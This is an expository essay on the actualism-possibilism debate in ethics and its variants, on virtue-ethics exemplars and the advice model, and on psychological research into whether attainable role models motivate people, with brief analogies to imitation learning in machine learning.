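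Jacob Ross, whose own view is a form of securitism, objects to Portmore's version. He imagines a good person whom kidnappers will partly corrupt. The best intention she can form now would lead her to kill one person in five years, while others would lead her to kill two. But when the day comes, she will be able to avoid killing anyone. On Portmore's view, a course in which she kills one person is permissible as of now, even though she must kill nobody when the day arrives. Ross thinks she should already be obligated to kill nobody on that day, because by then it will be up to her. Securitists could answer that we should plan around future actions of our own that we can't control now, just as we plan around what other people will do. That seems reasonable for planning, but it is uncomfortable to hear from someone whose future actions include killing.

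### Hybridism

Travis Timmerman and Yishai Cohen developed *hybridism* in 2016 to keep what seems right in both of the original views. In Timmerman's version, a person's moral obligation is what possibilists say it is, but there is also a practical "ought" that takes her shortcomings into account. If she can't now secure the best course, she practically ought to choose the least bad one she can secure. Procrastinate is therefore morally obliged to agree and write the review, but if nothing she intends now would get it written, she practically ought to decline. Sally practically ought to buy the ticket that saves two people, but we can blame her for not saving three.

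Michael McKinsey had proposed something similar in 1979, with one level of obligation for each better course that the person fails to take. Suppose Ben can press no button or press one of three, which kill one, two and three people. If he presses the button that kills three, he violates a primary obligation to kill no one, a secondary obligation to kill only one person, and a tertiary obligation to kill only two. If he presses the button that kills two, he violates only the first two obligations. McKinsey could therefore say that some wrong acts are better than others. In Procrastinate, the secondary obligation would be to decline.

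Timmerman says hybridists should "act like actualists, even though they are obligated to act like possibilists". This separates deciding what to do from judging whether someone deserves blame, which the rival views mix together. It works well for Procrastinate and for Sally, but less well for the murderer. Hybridists can blame him for killing one person, which actualists apparently can't, but they must still say that he ought, in the practical sense, to kill that person if he can't presently secure the better course. Timmerman claims that hybridism is immune to the charge of recommending bad behaviour, but he has shown only that someone who follows the recommendation is still open to criticism. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, nevertheless conclude that some form of hybridism is the most plausible view.

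### Probabilism

The arguments so far assume there is a fact about what Procrastinate would freely do if she agreed. In *Probabilism*, Cohen and Timmerman question this. They argue that a person is free only if what she does remains unsettled until she does it. If it were already true today that Jones will do something tomorrow, the matter would be settled, and it wouldn't be up to Jones. They extend the argument to what people would do in given circumstances. On this view there is no fact about what Procrastinate would freely do, only a chance greater than 0 and less than 1 that she would write the review.

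A person should then choose the act available now that has the highest expected value. With the scores above, Procrastinate should agree if the chance of a review is over 60%. In general, if the best, middle and worst outcomes are worth B, M and W, she should begin if the chance p of following through satisfies

p > (M − W)/(B − W).

This helps explain why people's intuitions change from case to case. Cohen and Timmerman describe a doctor, Stella, whose patient needs two injections. Both together will cure him, but the first alone will harm him. If the first alone would kill him and he could live with his illness, most people will probably think that Stella shouldn't start unless she is very likely to finish. If he will die tomorrow without the cure, starting seems worthwhile even if she is unlikely to finish. The formula gives both answers. With Procrastinate's scores, changing the worst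 outcome from 0 to −10,000 raises the required chance from 60% to 99.6%. Lowering the middle outcome from 60 to 1 instead reduces it to 1%.

Another common example is an invitation to an ex-partner's wedding. In one version, Cohen and Timmerman assign a value of 20 to attending and staying sober, 15 to staying away, and −20 to attending and getting drunk. They don't apply probabilism to this version, but the formula would require an 87.5% chance of staying sober for attending to match staying away.

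Anyone who thinks free choice is compatible with determinism will reject the argument about the future. But they could still use the formula to work out Procrastinate's subjective obligation, which is what she ought to do when she doesn't know whether she would write the review.

Probabilism doesn't entirely avoid the complaint about bad character. Cohen and Timmerman answer it for cases in which Stella is unable to give the second injection and so plausibly has no duty to give it. But if Procrastinate is so lazy that she has only a 5% chance of writing the review, she can still write it, and her laziness makes declining the right choice. Cohen and Timmerman say in a footnote that they would prefer hybridism if there were facts about what people would freely do, and that a form of hybridism could be combined with probabilism. A probabilist who wants to blame Procrastinate for more than her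 laziness probably needs that combination.

The table shows what each view implies for two versions of Procrastinate. In both versions, she is disposed to agree in bad faith, and if she did, she would break her promise. The versions differ in whether a sincere decision today would make her keep it. Probabilists reject both descriptions because they think there is no such fact, so their row gives the test they would use instead.

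| View | A sincere decision wouldn't help | A sincere decision would work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possibilism | Agree and write the review | Agree and write the review |
| Goldman's 1976 actualism | Decline | Decline |
| Jackson and Pargetter's actualism | Agree and write the review, among whole courses; decline, among first steps | The same |
| Securitism | Decline | Agree and write the review |
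| Hybridism | Morally, agree and write the review; practically, decline | Agree and write the review, in both senses |
| Probabilism | Agree if the chance of a review is over 60% | The same test, using the chance after a sincere decision |

### "Ought implies can"

On all these views, nobody ought to do what she can't do, a principle called *ought implies can*. Suppose the student's paper depends on mathematics that Procrastinate can't follow and couldn't learn in time. Then she can't both accept and write a useful review, so possibilists and actualists agree that her best option is to decline. *Probabilism* likewise implies that Stella shouldn't give the first injection if she can't give the second.

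Suppose that Procrastinate has a colleague who knows the mathematics. The colleague would agree and write an excellent review. If Procrastinate copied the colleague's first step, she would agree too, and the student would get no offer. No view in this debate supports copying that step. A possibilist asks what the learner itself could do, and so would not tell it to act like an expert it cannot match. When the expert's course is strictly impossible for the learner, possibilists and actualists both discard it and look for the best remaining course.

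Two mistakes about follow-through can look alike. AggreVaTe, the training method that lets the expert finish the task after each of the learner's trial actions, values a step by what the expert would do next. A possibilist instead values it by what the learner could do next. In cliff walking, for example, Q-learning assumes the agent will make the best moves it could, while Sarsa allows for the random moves it will make. The disagreement between possibilists and actualists therefore matters for imitation only when the learner can take the expert's first step and could take the later ones, but would go wrong.

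Professor Procrastinate fails because of her character, and most of the philosophical literature focuses on such failures. But Goldman and Krister Bykvist allow for other causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person may fail to follow through because she is ignorant, lacks the dexterity, or can't comprehend some future act. These causes are closer to the reasons a learner fails.

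### When the learner is clumsy or ignorant

The chess player who takes an engine's advice and then loses track of the plan is a good parallel to Procrastinate. She is physically able to make each recommended move, but would probably miss one. Whether she "can" play the whole line depends on what "can" means.

On Goldman's 1976 account of ability, a person can perform a series of acts if she can do the first, would then be able to do the second, and so on. By this test the chess player can play the line, at least if moving the right piece is enough. In 1978 Goldman replaced this account with a stricter one, on which a person can do something later only if she would do it if she now wanted to. The chess player does want to play the whole line and still wouldn't, so by the stricter test she can't. Goldman made the change because people couldn't make practical use of a recommendation to do things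 that no present desire would lead them to do. This reason seems even more convincing when a person lacks the skill rather than the will.

Possibilism can be less reckless than it first appears when the learner is clumsy. A learner that slips by chance while walking along a ledge can choose to attempt each step but can't choose to succeed. If only what one can control matters, as Zimmerman says, a possibilist can treat the attempt as the option and include the risk of falling in its value. The learner should then take the safe road, as an actualist would also say if the learner would in fact fall.

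Ignorance raises a different difficulty. The learner at the two identical doors can give up a little reward to look through a window first. If it would guess wrong without looking, a possibilist concerned with objective obligations will say that it ought to walk past the window, since it could then open the right door and earn 1. An actualist will say that it ought to look and earn 0.9. But if the learner would guess right, the actualist will also say that it ought to walk past. The learner can't use any of this advice, because it doesn't know which door it should open. It needs to know what it ought to do given its evidence, which is to look, because guessing earns nothing on average. Zimmerman's version of possibilism, which is based on the expected value of the acts a person can intentionally perform, would presumably also imply that the learner ought to look, since it can't intentionally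 open the right door without looking.

The usual objections to actualism are much weaker when a learner fails from clumsiness or ignorance, because they depend on the idea that a bad character shouldn't release anyone from a duty. A beginner who chooses a simpler chess opening because she would mishandle the engine's isn't escaping a duty, and neither is a short-armed robot that uses a different grip. The worst-outcome objection to possibilism still applies, since a player who starts a line she won't be able to follow loses the game whether the cause is laziness or lack of skill. Actualism is therefore more plausible for a clumsy or ignorant learner than for Sally.

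But the person training the learner can often change how it would continue. If a developer could easily train a robot to finish a task, its present unreliability is a poor reason to have it avoid the task permanently. A securitist would treat a failure as fixed only if the developer can't presently prevent it. GUITAR, the algorithm that trains the last steps of a task before the earlier ones, does something similar, because it evaluates a first step after it has already improved the learner's follow-through. Actualists can also count the benefits of practice, just as they count what reading tonight would do for Andy.

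## Following a moral exemplar or taking the exemplar's advice

Actualists and possibilists both start with the options open to the person choosing, whereas many virtue ethicists, who put character before rules or consequences, start with a more virtuous person. In Rosalind Hursthouse's version of the idea, which is the best known, an act is right if and only if a virtuous person, acting in character, would do it in the circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* notes that full virtue is rare and that even fairly virtuous people have blind spots. Most people who apply Hursthouse's criterion are therefore trying to copy someone they can't match.

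### The liar's list

Robert Johnson objected in "Virtue and Right" (2003) that some acts are right even though a virtuous person would never do them. In his main example, a habitual liar who wants to reform writes down her lies to give herself a reason to stop. This seems right, and even admirable. But a fully honest person has no lies to write down, so Hursthouse's criterion implies that keeping the list isn't right.

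*Virtues for the Imperfect* (Nieswandt and Hlobil, 2018) describes other cases with the same structure. Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast because he couldn't otherwise resist the Sirens, while a perfectly temperate sailor wouldn't need the rope. Somebody who has rashly made two conflicting promises should break the less important one, though a virtuous person would have taken care not to make both. *Four Solutions to the Alleged Incompleteness of Virtue Ethics* (McAleer, 2010) extends the problem to feelings. People who have done wrong ought to feel ashamed, but a fully virtuous person never has anything to be ashamed of.

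McAleer thinks the objection is best read as a claim that the criterion is incomplete, because it leaves out the duties of people who need to improve. This is a large omission if full virtue is rare.

One reply is that what a person ought to do isn't always right, a distinction Russell (2008) defends in *That "Ought" Does Not Imply "Right"*. In a tragic dilemma, there is still something one ought to do, but every option may be too terrible to call right. Similarly, the liar ought to keep her list, but keeping it doesn't earn the full approval that "right" expresses. Van Zyl (2011), in *What About Ought?*, answers that this deals with only half of Johnson's objection. Virtue ethicists still have to explain why the liar ought to keep the list, and they can't do so by asking what a virtuous person would do.

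Tiberius, in *How to Think About Virtue and Right*, proposes copying the virtuous person's reasons instead of her acts. A virtuous person tells the truth out of respect for others, and the liar can keep a list for the same reason. McAleer objects, using the example of the television series *Dexter*, in which a serial killer hunts criminals who have escaped punishment, while his step-sister, a detective, tries to catch murderers like him. Both want justice and a safer city. If we describe reasons loosely enough for the liar to share them with an honest person, those reasons may also support terrible acts.

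Van Zyl adds that a virtuous person's reasons can mislead someone with different weaknesses. A virtuous person might accept a party invitation because it would be lovely to see everyone. A man who would drink too much there, or lose his temper on seeing his former partner with someone new, has reasons to decline that the virtuous person doesn't have, and should probably stay at home.

Van Zyl and McAleer each suggest avoiding what a vicious person would do. A vicious person wouldn't try to improve, so the liar would be wrong not to try. Nieswandt and Hlobil reply that nobody can be fully vicious, because many vices are opposite extremes, and one can't be both cowardly and rash about the same thing. And a person with only some vices characteristically does many innocent things, so an act isn't wrong just because she would do it.

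Nieswandt and Hlobil's own solution is to ask what a fully virtuous person would do if she became a habitual liar. She might well keep a list, since a good character includes dispositions to reform, even if she never needs them. But this depends on how much of her good character she would keep, because someone corrupt enough to lie habitually might no longer care about stopping. Nieswandt and Hlobil also tie right action to the kinds of practical reasoning that people must be disposed to do for a society to flourish. That gives a reason to approve of the list, but the answer then depends more on an account of flourishing than on the virtuous person.

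Curzer (2023) goes further and rejects Hursthouse's criterion as one of several idealizations that virtue ethics doesn't need.

### Example and advice

An honest person who would never keep a list of lies could still advise a liar to keep one. Michael Smith developed this distinction in "Internal Reasons" (1995), as part of a debate about what people have reason to do. Both of the models he compares refer to a fully rational version of the person:

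- The *example model*: a person has reason to do what her fully rational self would want to do in those circumstances.
- The *advice model*: a person has reason to do what her fully rational self would want her to do, given how she actually is.

Smith illustrates this with a case adapted from Gary Watson. A squash player has suffered a humiliating defeat and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent in the face with his racquet. His fully rational self would be calm, and would walk over and shake hands. If the actual player walked over, he would hit his opponent. The example model implies that he should walk over anyway. On the advice model, he should smile politely and leave as soon as he can.

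*Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (Tubert, 2016) explains that the example model commits the *conditional fallacy*. A person can have good reason to look for information or to become more rational, but her fully rational self would do neither, because she already has the information and is rational. Similarly, the expert at the two identical doors never looked through the window because she already had the information.

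In *The concept of 'rationality' in the practical sphere*, García Duque (2019) doubts that the two models are distinct. If the player is calm enough to take advice, he may be calm enough to shake hands, and then his rational self could advise him to shake hands. This is a fair point about some angry players, but the models still differ for any player who can walk away but can't safely go over to shake hands.

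The advice can also depend on how likely the player is to lose control. Suppose a handshake is worth 1, leaving is worth 0, and a blow to the face is worth −20. The adviser should tell him to go over only if the chance that he will keep his temper is above 20/21, or about 95%. The example model does not include this calculation, because the rational self is in no danger of losing his temper.

Johnson, in an earlier paper, and David Sobel object that the advice model breaks the link between reasons and motives. Smith and his critics are discussing *internalism*, the view that a reason must be able to move the person who has it. The reason to leave the court might not move either player, because the calm player doesn't need to leave and the angry player may not see why he should.

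Tubert answers that a good adviser considers what the player can recognize and act on, as well as his basic desires. On her version, the danger of violence gives him a reason to leave only if he could, in his actual circumstances, leave because of it. This restores the link to motivation, but it means that a player too furious to respond to the danger would have no reason to leave, and he already has no reason to shake hands. Critics of actualism similarly object that people shouldn't be able to lose their obligations by being bad enough.

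A moral exemplar is also a different person from one's own rational self. Smith thinks that full rationality would eventually lead everyone to the same desires about what to do in given circumstances, so it wouldn't matter whom one asked. Overton (1996), in a review of Smith's paper, sees no obvious reason why rational reflection would have to change all of a person's arbitrary desires. If Overton is right, an exemplar's advice may partly reflect the exemplar's own tastes. Even an exemplar without this bias has to know the weaknesses of the person they are advising. Someone who has never been tempted to hit an opponent may not realise that the handshake is dangerous.

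### Admiring what one cannot do

Linda Zagzebski built a whole moral theory on exemplars in *Exemplarist Moral Theory* (2017). She borrows an idea from the philosophy of language. People could talk about water long before they knew its chemistry, because they could point to some and use "water" to mean "stuff like that". In her theory, "good person" likewise means "a person like that", and we pick out the examples by admiration that survives reflection. We then study these people to find out what goodness consists of. A virtue, for instance, is a trait we admire in them on reflection.

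Zagzebski distinguishes admiration for natural talent from admiration for acquired excellence. We admire a sprinter's natural speed without wanting to copy it, since we know we can't. When we admire an acquired excellence, such as courage or generosity, we normally want to emulate it, but our situation or abilities may prevent us. One of Zagzebski's heroes is Leopold Socha, who hid Jews in the sewers of Lwów during the German occupation. Someone who admires Socha but would panic underground can still try to acquire his concern for people in danger and act on it in ways she can manage.

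Her theory therefore doesn't imply that we ought to do every act we admire. She also separates virtuous acts, which exemplars characteristically do, from right acts. Roughly, an act is right for a person if an exemplar would judge that, in that person's circumstances, the balance of reasons favours doing it. This definition is close to the advice model, and it lets an honest exemplar endorse the liar's list.

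The theory depends heavily on admiring the right people. Zagzebski's example of a saint was Jean Vanier, who founded the L'Arche communities for people with intellectual disabilities. In 2020 an inquiry commissioned by L'Arche found that he had sexually abused several women. Zagzebski allows for mistaken admiration, so she can drop Vanier as an exemplar and keep the theory. But many thoughtful people had admired him for decades, which suggests that reflecting on what we know of someone is a weak safeguard when he hides his worst conduct.

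### The theorem of the second best

When a person can acquire only some of an exemplar's traits, it can be a mistake to acquire as many as possible. Economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed why in "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956). The best possible outcome usually requires several conditions to hold together. They proved that if one of the conditions cannot hold, then in general it is no longer best to satisfy the others. It also follows that an outcome that satisfies more of the conditions isn't necessarily better than one that satisfies fewer.

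Their subject was economic policy, but an invented case shows how the result could apply to character. An exemplar tells a friend everything that is wrong with the friend's work, and does it with great tact. Let *f* be the share of the criticism that somebody voices and *t* that person's tact, both from 0 to 1. The friend learns in proportion to *f*. Hurt grows with the square of *f*, because each further criticism stings more, and tact reduces it. The value of the conversation is

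V = 10f − 10(1 − t)f².

| Tact | Says nothing | Says half | Says everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (t = 0) | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Moderate (t = 0.5) | 0 | 3.75 | 5 |
| The exemplar's (t = 1) | 0 | 5 | 10 |

A person with no tact does best by voicing half of the criticism. If she then becomes as frank as the exemplar, she is closer to the ideal in one respect and no further from it in any other, but the conversation becomes worthless. Similarly, Stella's patient needs both injections and is harmed by the first alone.

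The theorem supports the claim that a step towards an ideal can make things worse, but not that such steps usually do. In the table, going from silence to half the criticism helps even the most tactless person, and once tact reaches 0.5, complete frankness is best. A step can make things worse here because the value of frankness depends on tact. If the two traits contributed separately, so that V = 10f + 5t, even a tactless person should say everything. So anyone who uses the theorem to argue against copying an exemplar's trait first has to show that the trait's value depends on another trait that the learner lacks and can't acquire. The second condition matters because a tactless person who can learn tact has a better option than saying less.

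The best level for an imperfect person can also lie beyond the exemplar's. Aristotle advised people to pull away from their own failing towards the opposite extreme, which for a coward means aiming at rashness. He meant this overshoot as training for reaching the middle, not as a permanent second best.

### Do attainable models move people more?

The philosophical arguments are about which acts are right, while psychologists have studied whether a role model far better than we are makes us try harder or give up.

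In "Superstars and Me", Penelope Lockwood and Ziva Kunda (1997) had students who planned to become teachers or accountants read about an outstanding teacher or accountant and then rate themselves. Reading about a star in their own field raised students' self-ratings, while reading about one in the other field had no effect. In another study, accounting students read about a brilliant student in the final year of their programme. First-year students, who still had time to achieve as much, rated themselves more highly afterwards, but final-year students did not. These experiments measured how students saw themselves, not whether they later achieved more.

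Han, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Attainable and Relevant Moral Exemplars Are More Effective than Extraordinary Exemplars*, measured behaviour. They randomly assigned 59 Korean undergraduates to read about attainable volunteers, unattainable volunteers or morally neutral news. The two sets of volunteer stories differed only in the hours volunteered, which were up to about three a week in the attainable versions and nine or more in the unattainable ones. One tutor, for example, taught disadvantaged children for about an hour a week in one version and about 15 in the other. Six weeks later, 54 of the students reported their own volunteering.

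Students who read the attainable stories increased their volunteering hours more than those who read the news, by 0.73 standard deviations. The unattainable stories made no clear difference. The most important comparison, between attainable and unattainable stories, was not statistically significant for hours (p = 0.17), only for whether a student volunteered at all. The abstract's claim that attainable stories worked better than unattainable ones therefore rests on the second measure. The students who read about volunteers also wrote letters urging friends to volunteer, which the news readers did not, so the letters may account for some of the gain over the news group.

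In the second experiment, 107 of 111 eighth-graders in four classes at a middle school in Seoul completed the study. For eight weekly sessions, two classes discussed the good deeds of people they knew, such as friends, relatives and teachers. The other two discussed figures such as Mother Teresa and Martin Luther King Jr. Afterwards, the students who had discussed people they knew volunteered more often than the others (f = 0.22, slightly below the conventional threshold for a medium effect), though they expressed no stronger intention to volunteer. The two groups found their exemplars equally excellent and uplifting.

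Each group had only two classes, so other differences between the classes could explain some of this. There was also no group without exemplars, so the experiment doesn't show whether the famous figures did any harm. And people the students know are both easier to emulate and more like the students, as Han and colleagues acknowledge, so either quality could have made the difference.

Hyemin Han and another group of colleagues tested the two explanations separately in *Which Moral Exemplars Inspire Prosociality?* (2022), using stories that varied how similar the exemplar was to the reader and how demanding the act was. Similarity mattered more than attainability, at least for easy forms of help such as a small donation. This result weakens the case for the 2017 paper's emphasis on attainability but supports its advice to use exemplars students can identify with.

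Attainability may still matter for harder tasks. *Testing the motivational effects of attainable role models* (2021) reports four studies with 2,165 participants in total, in which role models raised people's estimates of their own chance of success, and with them their motivation and goals. People hardly need such encouragement to make a small donation, because nearly everyone already expects to be able to make one.

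### The case for high ideals

Curzer calls using ideals as goals "not only unhelpful, but pernicious". Some psychological evidence supports this view. Han and colleagues cite experiments by Benoît Monin in which people tended to dislike *moral rebels*, who take a principled stand that others have avoided. Monin suggests that observers feel inferior by comparison and protect themselves by resenting the rebel.

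However, a model has to be better than we are to show us what we lack. Kristján Kristjánsson argues that noticing the lack produces a painful emotion that can move us to improve. Immanuel Kant gave ideals a more modest use in the *Critique of Pure Reason*. He thought that we can never become the perfectly wise person the Stoics described, but that we can judge ourselves against that person and so improve. Johnson's objection doesn't count against this use, because the liar can measure her progress against a fully honest person while keeping a list that such a person would never keep.

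Research on goals also gives some support to aiming high. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham concluded in a 2002 review that specific, difficult goals usually lead to better performance than easy goals or encouragement to do one's best. The benefit depends on commitment to the goal and levels off when people reach the limit of their ability. So the evidence favours difficult goals that people can still reach.

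An extraordinary example might also do more good while motivating fewer people. Suppose 100 students hear about the tutor who gives 15 hours a week, and ten of them respond by giving six hours each. Another 100 hear about the tutor who gives one hour, and 40 of them give one hour each. The attainable example motivates four times as many students but produces 40 hours of tutoring instead of 60. Han and colleagues' first experiment showed no sign of such an effect, but with 17 or 18 students in each group, it could easily have missed a few who responded strongly.

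A teacher can also change how attainable an extraordinary person seems. Xiaodong Lin-Siegler and colleagues tested this in 2016 with about 400 high-school students in New York. Some read about the achievements of Albert Einstein, Marie Curie and Michael Faraday, and others read about the same scientists' failed experiments or personal hardships. Those who read about the struggles later got better science grades than the others.
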